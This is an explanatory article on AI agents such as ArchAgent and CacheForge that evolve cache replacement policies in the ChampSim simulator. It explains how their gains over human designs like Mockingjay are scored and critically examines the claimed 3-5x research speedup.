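# How much AI agents speed up computer-architecture research, and how the speedup is measured

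## What computer architects design and how designs are scored

Computer architects design processors. They decide what units a chip contains, how those units connect, and what rules govern them. Much academic work concerns microarchitecture, which is the internal organisation of a processor (its caches, predictors and pipelines), not the instructions it accepts. Two chips that run the same software can differ widely in speed because their microarchitectures differ. Researchers usually propose a better version of one component and test it in a software simulator, since making a physical chip for every idea would take years.

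In 2026 AI agents began to do some of this work. An agent here is a system in which language models write code for a new component, run it in the simulator, and revise it based on the score. In *ArchAgent*, Gupta, Jain and colleagues (2026) estimated that their agent made its gains 3 to 5 times faster than the humans behind earlier designs. To interpret this estimate, readers need to know what counts as a gain in this field and how small gains usually are.

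### Caches and the choice of what to evict

A modern processor can complete several instructions in one clock cycle, but a request to main memory takes hundreds of cycles. Caches are small, fast memories on the chip that reduce this delay by keeping copies of data the program has used. They store data in fixed-size blocks, also called lines, and they work because programs tend to reuse the same data.

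Most processors have several levels of cache. *SHiP* (Wu, Jaleel and colleagues, 2011), for example, simulates a system with a 32 KB first-level data cache that takes 1 cycle to access, a 256 KB second-level cache that takes 10, and a last-level cache (LLC) with 1 MB per core that takes 30. Main memory takes 200 cycles. The LLC is the largest and slowest memory on the chip and the last one the processor checks before going off-chip, so a miss there adds far more delay than a miss at any earlier level.

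A full cache must evict an old block to store a new one, and the replacement policy is the rule for choosing which block to evict. Each block can go in only one small group of slots, often 16, so the evicted block must come from the new block's group. The traditional policy, least recently used (LRU), evicts the block that has gone unused the longest. It is based on the assumption that a program will soon reuse data it used recently.

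That guess goes badly wrong when a program loops over slightly more data than the cache can hold. Take a cache with room for two blocks and a program that reads A, B, C over and over:

| Access | Block | Cache after, under LRU | LRU | Cache after, under Belady's rule | Belady |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | miss | A | miss |
| 2 | B | A, B | miss | A, B | miss |
| 3 | C | B, C | miss | A, C | miss |
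| 4 | A | C, A | miss | A, C | hit |
| 5 | B | A, B | miss | B, C | miss |
| 6 | C | B, C | miss | B, C | hit |
| 7 | A | C, A | miss | A, B | miss |
| 8 | B | A, B | miss | A, B | hit |
| 9 | C | B, C | miss | A, C | miss |

LRU never hits, because it always evicts the block that the program will read next. The columns on the right follow Laszlo Belady's 1966 rule, which evicts the block whose next use is furthest in the future. At access 3, for instance, it evicts B, because the program will read A at access 4 and B at access 5. After the first three reads, which miss under any rule, Belady's rule hits on every second access.

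Belady's rule produces the fewest misses possible, but no chip can run it because it requires knowing the future. It serves as a benchmark, and the better human designs of the past fifteen years are largely attempts to predict, from a program's past, what Belady's rule would have done.

### SHiP, Hawkeye and Mockingjay

The agent studies repeatedly use three of these designs for comparison. All three use the address of the instruction that loaded a block (the program counter, or PC) to predict the block's reuse. For example, an instruction that streams once through a large array keeps loading blocks that won't be needed again, and hardware can detect this pattern.

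SHiP, from 2011, keeps a table of counters indexed by the address of the instruction that loaded a block. An instruction's counter goes up when a block it loaded gets a hit and down when one is evicted without a hit. When the counter is at zero, SHiP marks the instruction's new blocks for early eviction.

*Back to the Future* (Jain and Lin, 2016) introduced Hawkeye. Belady's rule can be computed exactly for past accesses, so Hawkeye works out which blocks the rule would have kept and favours new blocks loaded by the same instructions. This helps only if future accesses resemble past ones, and they mostly do. *Performance and Energy Assessment of Last-Level Cache Replacement Policies* (Péneau, Novo and colleagues, 2017) cites a finding that the optimal decision for a given block stays the same about 90% of the time.

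SHiP and Hawkeye both sort blocks into two classes, roughly those worth keeping and those not. *Effective Mimicry of Belady's MIN Policy* (Shah, Jain and Lin, 2022) introduced Mockingjay, which instead predicts when each block will next be used and evicts the block whose predicted time is furthest from the present. This can be a block whose predicted time has long passed, on the assumption that the prediction was probably wrong. Mockingjay was the best published policy when AI agents began designing policies, and it is the design they tried to beat.

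### Prefetchers and branch predictors

A prefetcher fetches data before the program requests it. The simplest kind fetches the next block, while more advanced kinds detect patterns, such as the use of every fourth block, and fetch the blocks that should come next. A branch predictor predicts which way the program will go at each conditional jump, so the processor can start on the following instructions without waiting. If the prediction is wrong, the processor has to discard that work, which wastes tens of cycles according to *Agentic Architect* (Blasberg, Kypriotis and Skarlatos, 2026).

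Prefetching also changes how much a replacement policy helps. If the prefetcher brings an evicted block back before it is needed, the eviction does little harm. Researchers therefore report results for replacement policies with prefetchers on and off, and the gains over LRU are usually smaller with them on.

### The score

The usual measure of performance is IPC, the number of instructions a processor completes per clock cycle. To compare a new policy with LRU, one runs the same program under both and divides the new IPC by the old. The result is that program's IPC speedup. (This is a property of a processor design. How many times faster an agent reaches a given gain than human researchers did is a separate quantity, which the following sections call research speedup.)

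Averaging over programs calls for a geometric mean: multiply the *n* ratios together and take the *n*-th root. With three invented programs:

| Program | IPC under LRU | IPC under new policy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.50 | 0.60 | 1.20 |
| Q | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| R | 2.00 | 1.98 | 0.99 |

The product of the ratios is 1.188 and its cube root is about 1.059, so an architect would report a 5.9% IPC speedup over LRU. All of the speedup comes from program P, and R got slower. The single number doesn't show this, so careful papers also plot each program separately.

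The geometric mean has two advantages over the arithmetic mean. If one program doubles in speed and another halves, they average to no change. Readers can also compare two policies by dividing their scores, whatever the baseline. If Mockingjay scores 1.057 over LRU and Hawkeye scores 1.045, Mockingjay is about 1.1% faster than Hawkeye (1.057/1.045 ≈ 1.011). Papers in this field more often subtract the scores and report a lead of 1.2 percentage points. The two figures are close when gains are small but can diverge when gains are large.

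When several programs share a cache, researchers use weighted speedup. They divide each program's IPC when sharing the cache by its IPC when it has the cache to itself, add up the results, and compare the total with that under LRU. Without the weighting, a policy could score well by favouring whichever program already ran fastest.

### Traces, ChampSim and SPEC 2006

The IPC figures come from simulation. Most of this research uses ChampSim, an open-source simulator described in *The Championship Simulator* (Gober, Chacon and colleagues, 2022). ChampSim is trace-driven, which means it replays a recording of a real program, called a trace, through a model of a processor and counts the cycles. The trace contains every instruction the program executed, including the memory addresses it accessed and the branches it took. ChampSim doesn't recompute the program's results, which makes it faster and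 experiments easier to repeat, but also makes the simulation somewhat less realistic.

ChampSim has only about 5,000 lines of code and is designed so that researchers can swap out its branch predictors, branch target predictors, prefetchers and replacement policies. A replacement policy is a handful of C++ functions. One of the two main functions returns the slot to evict, and the other updates the policy's records after a hit or a fill. The rest of the simulated processor stays the same between experiments, so a difference in IPC must come from the part that changed.

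The traces most often come from SPEC CPU2006, a standard suite of benchmark programs that includes a C compiler, a file compressor and a video encoder. Researchers usually simulate only a representative stretch of each program, typically a billion instructions, which they pick with a tool called SimPoint. They also tend to keep only programs with more than one LLC miss per thousand instructions, because no replacement policy can do much for programs that barely use main memory.

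This filtering is reasonable, but it makes the gains look larger. Without prefetching, Shah and colleagues measured gains over LRU of 5.7% for Mockingjay and 4.5% for Hawkeye across their 33 memory-sensitive programs. Across the complete suites those programs came from, the gains were 3.9% and 3.2%, which reduced Mockingjay's lead from 1.2 percentage points to 0.7. SPEC may also not represent other software well. Gupta and colleagues point out that its programs have much smaller instruction footprints than the software that runs in large data centres.

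### The championships

Architects hold open contests for particular components, and the first for cache replacement was in 2010. The second Cache Replacement Championship, in 2017, drew 15 entries, and the agent studies rely on its format. Entrants received a version of ChampSim in which they could change only the replacement policy. The rules allowed each policy 32 KB of stored state per core and required working source code and a four-page write-up. They also forbade reading ahead in the trace, because the trace records everything the program will do, so an entry that read ahead could apply Belady's rule.

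The organisers tested every entry in four configurations: one core with a 2 MB LLC and four cores sharing 8 MB, each with and without prefetchers. They scored the single-core tracks by geometric-mean IPC speedup and the four-core tracks by weighted speedup, and the entry with the best aggregate score won. Jain and Lin took first place with a version of Hawkeye that they had to modify for prefetching. *Hawkeye*, the paper accompanying their entry, reported that the original policy ran 1% slower than plain LRU with the prefetchers on. The fixed budget also constrained the winning design, which used 31.8 KB of the 32 KB allowed.

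### How small the margins are

Gupta and colleagues report that a new policy usually beats the previous best by 1% to 3% on a single core, measured in gain over LRU, and that these leads are shrinking. On memory-intensive SPEC 2006 programs, they report that Mockingjay leads Hawkeye by 1.6% without prefetching and 1.2% with it. Some leads have been smaller. In the configuration with prefetchers, Jain and Lin's championship entry gained 2.25% over LRU on one core, compared with 2.09% for SHiP.

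A margin that size would mean little if the measurements were noisy, but they aren't noisy in the ordinary sense: the same policy on the same trace gives the same cycle count every time. The real uncertainty lies in the choice of programs and simulated hardware, and it is large. These are single-core gains over LRU as different studies reported them (the last three rows are without prefetching):

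| Study | Programs and LLC size | SHiP | Hawkeye | Mockingjay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | 24 games, multimedia, server and SPEC 2006 programs; 1 MB | 9.7% | – | – |
| Jain and Lin, 2016 paper | memory-intensive SPEC 2006; 2 MB | – | 8.4% | – |
| Jain and Lin, championship entry | SPEC 2006 programs sensitive to replacement; 2 MB | 3.4% | 4.5% | – |
| Shah and colleagues | 33 programs from SPEC 2006, SPEC 2017 and the GAP graph suite; 2 MB | 3.4% | 4.5% | 5.7% |
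| Gupta and colleagues | 19 memory-intensive SPEC 2006 programs; 2 MB | – | – | 11.4% |

Mockingjay's gain doubles between the last two rows, so gains can only be compared reliably within a single set-up. The size of a design's lead, and even which design leads, can also change. Shah and colleagues found Mockingjay 1.6 points ahead of Harmony (Hawkeye's extension for prefetching) with prefetching on, and 1.2 points ahead of Hawkeye without it, whereas Gupta and colleagues put Hawkeye ahead of Mockingjay.

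It is hard to say how much room for improvement remains. In Shah and colleagues' single-core tests without prefetching, Belady's rule gained only 6.0% over LRU, 0.3 percentage points more than Mockingjay. Belady's rule isn't a strict ceiling on IPC, though, because it minimises the number of misses, and some misses delay a program more than others. With a prefetcher running, it no longer guarantees even the fewest misses.

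Architects still care about gains of a few percent because the alternative, doubling the cache, takes up a lot of chip area. In the same tests, a 1 MB cache under Mockingjay outperformed a 2 MB cache under LRU.

### Why this research suits automation

A contest of this kind turns an architect's problem into one a program can work on. Each design is a short piece of code with a fixed interface, and the simulator reduces its performance to one number. The source code of earlier designs is often public, which provides a strong starting point and a known score to beat. Blasberg and colleagues make much the same case for applying agents to architecture, and add that the field already relied on standard benchmarks to drive progress. Organisers of the championships could compile, run and rank entries regardless of who wrote them, so agents can take part with hardly any change to the process.

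The same features make it possible to measure progress over time, which few research fields allow. SHiP, Hawkeye and Mockingjay can all run in one simulator on the same traces, so their results can be compared directly. Anyone who knows roughly how long each took to develop can then estimate a rate of improvement.

Scoring designs with a number also leads architects to favour whatever raises that number. Shah and colleagues knew that a gentler version of Mockingjay would raise its gain on one program, libquantum, from 2.5% to 8.3%, but would cut the average gain from 5.7% to 5.2%. They sensibly kept the version with the better average. The score also leaves out some judgements. ChampSim gives a policy access to more information than real hardware could plausibly supply, and Gober and colleagues leave it to researchers and reviewing committees to decide whether a design could be built.

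## How an AI agent designs a cache replacement policy

In February 2026, Gupta and colleagues at Berkeley, Google and Google DeepMind published ArchAgent, which treats a replacement policy as C++ code that language models can rewrite. They built it by connecting the ChampSim simulator to AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's general-purpose system for problems where a program can score the answers.

AlphaEvolve is an evolutionary coding agent. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a population of programs acted on by a generator and an evaluator. The generator, a language model, mutates some of the better programs. The evaluator, which the user normally writes, scores the results, and good versions seed the next round. Evolutionary algorithms are decades old, but they traditionally made random changes, and most random changes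 to C++ code don't compile. A language model can add a counter to a policy along with all the code that the counter needs.

FunSearch, Google DeepMind's earlier system of this kind, could not have done this job. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) report in *AlphaEvolve* that FunSearch evolved a single function of 10 to 20 lines, needed an evaluator that finished within 20 minutes on one processor, and used millions of samples from its language model. Their system, AlphaEvolve, can rewrite whole files of several hundred lines, allows evaluations that take hours, and needs only thousands of samples. The longer evaluations and smaller number of samples matter most here because processor simulations are slow.

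### What the researchers supplied

Gupta and colleagues told the model that it was an expert software developer and computer architect and that its task was to win the Cache Replacement Championship. Its policy had to achieve the highest possible IPC, be practical to implement in hardware, and store at most 48 KB of state, or it would be disqualified for exceeding the storage limit. They also gave the model documentation on ChampSim's interfaces and quirks, descriptions of the workloads and simulated processors, the literature on earlier policies such as SHiP and Mockingjay, and an idea of how much IPC was left to gain. Software assembled each prompt from a template and picked some parts at random so that the models would give more varied answers.

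The researchers also chose the seed design, the human design that the search starts from. They tried simple policies such as LRU but settled on Mockingjay's source code, because simulation was slow and starting from a better policy saved time. They annotated the file heavily. The agent's gains were therefore improvements on the best published policy.

Limits on the code took more work. The models sometimes ignored instructions and produced policies that were very long, hard to understand or impossible to build. The researchers capped the code at about 1,000 lines, lowered the scores of longer answers, and wrote a checker that counted lines and threw out versions over the limit. Storage had no such checker, since it is hard to work out from C++ code how many bits the hardware would need. For that limit they relied on the prompt and on reading the code themselves. (The successor system, which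 Gonzalez, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *ArchAgent v2*, applied to prefetchers, rejects over-budget designs automatically.)

The 48 KB limit is also looser than the championship's 32 KB. Mockingjay uses 31.91 KB on a single core, which leaves almost no room for additions under the 32 KB limit.

After a run produced a strong candidate, people checked by hand that hardware could implement it. They also caught Policy12, an earlier policy from the search whose score was due to a simulator error. The abstract's statement that ArchAgent generated a policy "without human intervention" can only refer to the search itself, which ran unattended. People did a good deal of preparation before the search and checked the result afterward.

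### One round of the search

Novikov and colleagues give the loop in six lines of pseudocode. For a cache policy, the steps are:

1. Sample a parent policy from a database of earlier versions, plus a few others as inspiration.
2. Build a prompt from these policies, their scores and the researchers' instructions.
3. Send the prompt to a language model. ArchAgent uses two, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Flash is faster and so yields more ideas per hour, while Pro makes fewer but better suggestions.
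4. Apply the model's edits to the parent. AlphaEvolve typically asks for edits as pairs, a block of existing code and the block that replaces it, so the model needn't reproduce the whole file.
5. Compile ChampSim with the new policy and simulate all the programs in parallel on a cluster. The policy's score is its geometric-mean IPC speedup over LRU.
6. Store the new policy and its score in the database.

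AlphaEvolve runs many such rounds at once and doesn't wait for one batch to finish before it starts another. Gupta and colleagues cut each SPEC simulation from the championship's billion instructions to at most 100 million so that it would finish within an hour. They ran the full billion only when validating finished policies. Some gains on the short runs disappeared on the longer ones.

In the first step, AlphaEvolve selects a policy to modify. If it always sampled the highest-scoring policy, it would soon be making small changes to one design, and it would never develop ideas that need several edits before they raise the score. Its database therefore combines two older methods. MAP-Elites groups programs by a trait such as code length and keeps the best in each group, so a short policy with a middling score can stay in the database alongside a long one with a high score. The other method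 divides the population into "islands" that evolve mostly separately.

### The four runs

| Run | Programs | What the agent could change | Instructions per program, search | Instructions per program, validation | Search time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy31 | 19 memory-intensive SPEC 2006 programs, one core | whole policy | 50–100 million | 1 billion | 18 days |
| Policy31-Tuned | the same 19 | 13 constants and thresholds | 1 billion | 1 billion | under 8 days |
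| Policy61 | 11 Google data-centre workloads, four cores | whole policy | 50 million | 75 million | 4 days |
| Policy62 | the same 11 | whole policy | 20 million | 75 million | 2 days |

The estimate that the agent was 3 to 5 times faster than humans rests on the 18 days for Policy31.

None of the four runs had held-out workloads, which are programs kept out of the search to test whether a gain generalises. Validation used longer stretches of the same programs. Vijay Janapa Reddi of Harvard, writing in 2026 on the blog Computer Architecture Today, argues that a design selected by this kind of search should pass at least one check outside it, such as held-out workloads or a second simulator. The validation of Policy31 partly meets this standard, since most of the billion instructions were not used in the search, but it doesn't show how Policy31 would perform on programs other than the 19 used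 in the search.

### What Policy31 adds to Mockingjay

Mockingjay gives every block a counter for the estimated time until its next use. The counter ranges from −15 to 15. It starts at the predicted value, falls by one for every eight accesses to the block's group of slots, and goes negative if the predicted time passes without a use. Mockingjay evicts the block whose counter is furthest from zero in either direction. Policy31 keeps this scheme and adds four mechanisms.

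"Hawks and Doves" counts how often the program has used each block. The count starts at 0 when the block enters the cache, rises by one with each hit, and stops at 3. When Policy31 has to evict something, it takes each block's distance from zero and subtracts a bonus for every counted use:

effective value = distance of the counter from zero − (uses × bonus per use)

It then evicts the block with the highest effective value. Gupta and colleagues don't give the size of the bonus, so this example assumes 2. It also uses four invented blocks instead of the usual 16:

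| Block | Mockingjay's counter | Distance from zero | Counted uses | Effective value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 12 | 3 | 12 − 6 = 6 |
| B | −9 | 9 | 0 | 9 − 0 = 9 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 1 | 5 − 2 = 3 |
| D | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 − 0 = 2 |

Mockingjay evicts A because it predicts that A's next use is the furthest away. Policy31 evicts B instead. The program has used A at least three times since it entered the cache, which is some evidence that the long prediction is wrong. B is overdue by about 72 accesses and has had no hits. Policy31's choice depends on the size of the bonus, since A and B would tie at 9 with a bonus of 1.

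The counters take up 8 KB, at two bits for each of the 32,768 blocks in a 2 MB cache. Mockingjay already uses 31.91 KB, so Policy31 would have needed about 40 KB, breaking the championship's 32 KB limit, unless the agent shrank something else. The extra storage alone probably doesn't explain Policy31's gain, because Shah and colleagues found a 43 KB version of Mockingjay only marginally better than the 32 KB one.

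The second mechanism is called Cache Pressure-Aware Adaptive Throttling. Mockingjay does not store a new block if it predicts that every block already in the group will be needed sooner. Shah and colleagues set one fixed rule for all programs, while Policy31 adjusts the rule as the program runs. When the overall miss rate is high, Policy31 stores fewer new blocks to protect the ones already in the cache.

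The other two mechanisms adjust Mockingjay's predictions. One, an "insertion quality predictor", identifies instructions that load blocks that are not used again. It lengthens the predicted time until reuse for those blocks, so they are more likely to be evicted early. The other favours keeping blocks that would be hard for a prefetcher to fetch again over blocks that it could easily bring back.

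These ideas would be familiar to a cache architect. SHiP already tracked instructions whose blocks go unused, policies that count uses are even older, and Mockingjay gives low priority to blocks that it predicts the prefetcher will fetch. The agent contributed a particular combination, in working code, that beat the best policy available. The result is still new logic, because Mockingjay has no usage counter and no setting of its constants would produce one.

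### Results on SPEC and the ablation

On the 19 SPEC programs, Policy31 gained 8.0% over LRU with prefetching, compared with 7.0% for Mockingjay. Without prefetching, the gains were 12.2% and 11.4%. Dividing the scores puts Policy31 ahead of Mockingjay by 0.9% with prefetching and 0.7% without, as Gupta and colleagues report. The improvement was fairly even across programs. In the same set-up with prefetching, Mockingjay led Hawkeye by 1.2%, so the agent's improvement was slightly smaller than the last one made by humans.

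Part of the lead may come from a closer fit to the test programs, because the agent optimised its policy for those same 19 programs. Shah and colleagues evaluated Mockingjay on a wider range, including 25 traces from Qualcomm. Testing both policies on programs outside the 19 would show how much the closer fit contributes to the lead.

To find out where the gain came from, Gupta and colleagues ran an ablation study with prefetching enabled, adding one mechanism at a time until the policy was complete. The usage counter and the throttling together contributed 0.8%, most of the improvement. The insertion quality predictor and the prefetch logic helped only a little, and only when all the other mechanisms were on. An architect short of chip area might well leave those two out.

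The researchers had to do this analysis by hand. The search optimises the total score and the length of the code, and a mechanism that contributes almost nothing can stay in the policy if it does no harm. Gupta and colleagues expect this kind of checking to remain a bottleneck unless it can also be automated.

### Tuning Policy31 to each program

For Policy31-Tuned, the agent could no longer write new logic and could change only 13 numbers in Policy31, such as the sizes of bonuses and penalties and the thresholds at which a mechanism starts to act. It chose a separate set of values for each of the 19 programs. A manufacturer could leave these numbers adjustable in the finished chip, and software could then load the best set for whatever program is running. Gupta and colleagues call this idea "post-silicon hyperspecialization".

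The tuned versions were 1.5% faster on average than plain Policy31. The paper reports their lead over Mockingjay as 2.4% in the abstract and 2.3% in the results section. (Compounding the 1.5% with Policy31's 0.9% lead over Mockingjay gives 2.4%.) The gains varied by program. The memory-intensive program mcf ran 8.1% faster than under Mockingjay, while calculix hardly benefited.

These gains are probably more inflated than Policy31's, because the agent tuned each set of values on a billion instructions of one program and then measured the gain on the same instructions. A trace is a fixed recording, so the tuned values may fit quirks of that recording as well as lasting features of the program. It is unknown how well they would work on the same program with different input.

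The comparison is also between a policy tuned to each program and Mockingjay, which uses one setting for all of them. Mockingjay has adjustable constants too, and they can affect its performance a lot. Its designers gave up a much larger gain on libquantum because one setting had to work for every program. Tuning Mockingjay for each program would make it a fairer baseline and would presumably reduce the 2.4% difference.

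### The ranking reverses on Google's traces

SPEC programs don't represent data-centre workloads well, so Gupta and colleagues ran two more searches on traces from Google's workloads. Deiana (2025) publicly released 12 of these in *Announcing Google Workload Traces Version 2*, and the study uses 11. The simulated processor has four cores, all running threads of the same workload. A policy's score is the average IPC of the four cores divided by their average IPC under LRU.

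| Programs | Prefetching | SHiP | Mockingjay | Policy31 | Policy61 | Policy62 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPEC 2006, one core | off | – | 11.4% | 12.2% | – | – |
| SPEC 2006, one core | on | – | 7.0% | 8.0% | – | – |
| Google traces, four cores | off | 3.0% | worse than LRU | – | 4.7% | 6.1% |
| Google traces, four cores | on | 2.9% | −9.5% | – | 5.4% | 8.2% |

Mockingjay, the best published policy on SPEC, was much worse than plain LRU on these workloads, and the best human-designed policy was SHiP, from 2011. Both searches still started from Mockingjay's code, and they repaired it in different ways.

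Policy61 keeps Mockingjay's method but changes the predictor's input. Mockingjay learns one prediction per instruction address. That works badly for a general-purpose routine such as memcpy, which copies data from one place to another. One part of a program may use it to copy small structures that are soon needed again, and another to copy a huge array that isn't needed again soon. Policy61 therefore mixes the address it looks up with the addresses of earlier instructions. It rotates its running record of those addresses by one bit and combines the result with the current address by exclusive-or, which gives 1 wherever two bits differ. For example, with made-up four-bit addresses and a record that starts empty, a copy instruction at 1000 produces 1110 if it follows an instruction at 0011, and 0010 if it follows one at 0101. The predictor can then learn a separate value for each case. Architects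 had published similar ideas before, though not for Mockingjay.

Over two days, the search removed both Mockingjay's prediction of reuse times and its rule for evicting by them, and ended with Policy62, which is very close to SHiP. The only recorded reason is that versions without those parts scored better and so became the parents of later versions. Gupta and colleagues attribute the reversal to data-centre software, which has deep chains of function calls, many threads and frequent switches between them. It also has far more code than SPEC programs. Mockingjay's predictor has 8,192 entries on a four-core chip and doesn't record which instruction an entry belongs to, so in a large program many unrelated instructions overwrite one another's predictions.

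This account fits the two changes that distinguish Policy62 from SHiP. The first is a 3-bit tag on every entry in the prediction table. When an instruction looks up an entry whose tag doesn't match, Policy62 resets the entry instead of using another instruction's history. With evenly spread tags, this would catch seven out of eight collisions.

The other change is that Policy62 lowers an instruction's score every time the instruction's access misses, without waiting for an eviction. SHiP, as Wu and colleagues designed it, lowers the score only when a block the instruction loaded is evicted without being reused. An 8 MB cache holds about 131,000 blocks, so an instruction that streams through new data could load thousands of them before SHiP lowered its score.

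Fast learning also helps most in a short test, because a policy that learns slowly has less time to benefit from its predictions. Validation ran for 75 million instructions on the Google traces, compared with a billion on SPEC. This shorter run may explain some of Policy62's lead over SHiP and some of Mockingjay's poor results. Gupta and colleagues ran their ablation only on Policy31, so no measurement separates the effects of the tag, the faster learning and the length of the test.

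With prefetching, Policy62 achieved a speedup of 8.2%, compared with 2.9% for SHiP. The paper subtracts these figures and reports a 5.3% improvement, but dividing the speedups (1.082/1.029) makes Policy62 about 5.15% faster than SHiP. The paper also uses subtraction to report a 17.8% recovery from Mockingjay's loss, which is nearly 20% when calculated as a ratio.

Five percent is a large margin for this field, but it isn't directly comparable to the smaller margin on SPEC. Researchers had spent years improving policies for SPEC, whereas none of the human policies compared here had been designed for these traces. Policy62 was both designed for these traces and tested on them. The prompt also included SHiP as an example of earlier work, so the agent didn't have to invent the approach it ended up with. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), a review of the system's first year, describes the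 cache work as taking two days instead of months of human effort. Two days is the search time for Policy62.

The traces only approximate the real programs. In *Google traces*, a thread on the mailing list of DynamoRIO (the tool that recorded them), one of the people behind the release explains that Google converted the programs to a synthetic instruction set and deliberately discarded some information to protect its intellectual property. The traces keep the dependencies between instructions, which strongly affect timing, but outsiders can't check how closely the simulated gains would match those on the real programs.

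### A similar system from another laboratory

The method works without AlphaEvolve. In *CACHEFORGE*, Mhapsekar, Aslrousta and colleagues (2026) built their own loop at North Carolina State University around the championship version of ChampSim and used it to generate 10,687 policies. The loop can start from an existing policy or from scratch. CacheForge keeps the search varied by requesting a small change after an improvement and a drastic one after a large drop in performance, whereas AlphaEvolve relies on its database. CacheForge also stores short written lessons from earlier attempts and adds the relevant ones to later prompts.

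Without these controls, Mhapsekar and colleagues saw failures that suggest how much the surrounding system contributes. The language model wrote code that didn't compile, used far more storage than the limit allowed, and repeated its mistakes from round to round. When given existing policies, it copied them too closely. When the score was based on hit rate, it found policies that raised the hit rate but sometimes lowered IPC, because they protected prefetched blocks that the program wasn't waiting for.

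On memory-intensive SPEC 2006 programs, CacheForge's best result was 10.15% over LRU and 2.71% over Hawkeye. It reports comparisons with LRU and entries from the 2017 championship, but not with Mockingjay. Its simulated processor also differs from ArchAgent's, so the 10.15% can't be compared with Policy31's 8.0%. Still, it shows that a second group beat the championship winner with the same basic method, in which a language model edits C++ code and a simulator scores the results.

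## Comparing the agent's time with the time humans took

The claim that ArchAgent was 3 to 5 times faster than humans comes from one chart. Gupta and colleagues asked the creators of earlier replacement policies how long each policy had taken to develop, and they plotted the policies' gains over LRU against those times. They counted only work on the policy itself, excluding tasks such as writing papers. For the agent, they used the 18 days of search that produced Policy31. The slopes on the chart are rates of progress, in percentage points of IPC speedup per day.

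The text of the paper doesn't state the development time of any human policy. It says only that each earlier improvement took several researchers several months. It also doesn't name the policy creators who answered. Akanksha Jain, who co-wrote the papers on Hawkeye and Mockingjay, is also an author of ArchAgent. Jain would know better than almost anyone how long those two designs took, but also belongs to the team whose new system the comparison favors. The paper doesn't mention checking the recalled times against dated records, such as the history of the code.

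### Time to an equal gain, and gain per day

The direct way to calculate research speedup is to fix the gain and divide the times:

time to an equal gain = human days to reach the gain ÷ agent days to reach the same gain

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, calls this ratio "human-relative cost at fixed score" in a survey of ways to measure agents' ability. "Cost" can mean time, money or the number of tokens a model processes, as long as the agent's and the human's are measured in the same unit.

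In practice a human team and an agent rarely stop at the same gain. One can then compare rates:

gain per day = (agent's gain ÷ agent's days) ÷ (humans' gain ÷ humans' days)

The units on the chart suggest that Gupta and colleagues compared rates, which can be roughly reconstructed from their figures. Policy31 beat Mockingjay by 0.9 points in 18 days, or 0.05 points a day. If the agent was 3 to 5 times faster, humans gained about 0.01 to 0.017 points a day. At that pace, they would have taken 72 to 120 days to achieve Mockingjay's 1.2-point lead over Hawkeye in the same set-up. That is roughly two and a half to four months, which fits the paper's "several months".

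These figures are implied and assume that Mockingjay is the comparison. The range of 3 to 5 may instead reflect different human policies, with the agent 3 times faster than one and 5 times faster than another. The 0.9 also comes from dividing the scores. Subtracting them (8.0% minus 7.0%) gives a full percentage point, which lowers the implied human time to between 65 and 108 days.

The choice of definition matters about as much. Gupta and colleagues describe Policy31's lead as similar to Mockingjay's. Someone who treated the two leads as equal would divide 72 and 120 days by 18 days and report from the same data that the agent was 4 to 6.7 times faster.

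Both calculations also may not hold for other targets. METR points out that the time ratio is the same at every target only if one side's progress curve is a copy of the other's, stretched in time. Suppose an agent reaches a one-point gain four times faster than humans but can never reach three points, while humans eventually do. Its speedup is 4 for the smaller gain and zero for the larger one. Gupta and colleagues have one finishing point for Policy31 and one for each human policy, which isn't enough to draw either curve.

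Progress within a search is uneven. In the longest search that Gonzalez and colleagues ran with ArchAgent v2, the largest step in the winning design's ancestry came around days 20 to 30, when a design improved on its parent by 4%. The average gain per day therefore depends on when the researchers stop the search.

### The human work on the agent's side

The 18 days cover only the search, not the prompts, annotations and code checker that people prepared beforehand or the manual checks and ablation study afterward. People also had to build software to restart interrupted simulations, because ChampSim can't save progress partway and a cancelled run of several days had to start over. Gupta and colleagues don't say how long any of this took.

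Suppose, for illustration, that the human work took 30 days and none of it overlapped with the search. The agent's side would then have taken 48 days instead of 18, its rate would fall from 0.05 to about 0.019 points a day, and the ratio would drop from 3–5 to about 1.1–1.9. In general, *h* days of non-overlapping human work multiply the original ratio by 18/(18 + *h*).

Most of the preparation is reusable, though, so it would be unfair to count all of it against one policy. The table splits the hypothetical 30 days into 20 days of set-up, which several designs can share, and 10 days of checking, which each new design needs again.

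| Designs sharing the set-up | Search days per design | Set-up days per design | Checking days per design | Research speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 20 | 10 | 1.1–1.9 |
| 4 | 18 | 5 | 10 | 1.6–2.7 |
| 20 | 18 | 1 | 10 | 1.9–3.1 |

Even with 20 designs, the ratio doesn't return to 3–5, because reusing the set-up doesn't reduce the time spent on checking. Gupta and colleagues used one system for all four of their runs, but the set-up can't always be reused unchanged. Gonzalez and colleagues had to add automatic storage checks and a new way of dividing up the search to move from cache replacement to prefetchers.

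Software companies offer some evidence that time spent checking an agent's work should be counted separately. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Coding agents raised coding productivity, but the firms' output didn't rise to match. Reviews took longer, and reviewers sent back a larger share of the changes for revision. Reviewers seem likely to face the same problem with a cache policy that can run to 1,000 lines and was written by a system that sometimes ignores its storage limit.

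The people who designed the human policies may also have left preparation out of their time estimates. The organisers of the 2017 championship gave entrants a working simulator and traces, and an entrant who was asked years later how long a policy took might not count the weeks spent learning to use them. The 1.1–1.9 range therefore shows that a fairly ordinary amount of unreported preparation could remove most of the reported speedup, but it isn't a corrected estimate.

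### Days, labour, money and simulator time

Calendar time is the right measure for anyone who wants to know how soon a better design will exist. It also favours the agent, because a search runs 168 hours a week and a full-time researcher works about 40. That ratio, 4.2, falls within the agent's calendar-time speedup of 3 to 5 times. The paper doesn't say whether Mockingjay's creators reported calendar days or working days. If they meant calendar days, and one person had done all the work, the agent would have been only about 0.7 to 1.2 times as fast per hour worked. But several people worked on Mockingjay, and their simulations presumably ran overnight as well. If they meant working days, the agent's calendar-time speedup would be higher, at about 4 to 7 times.

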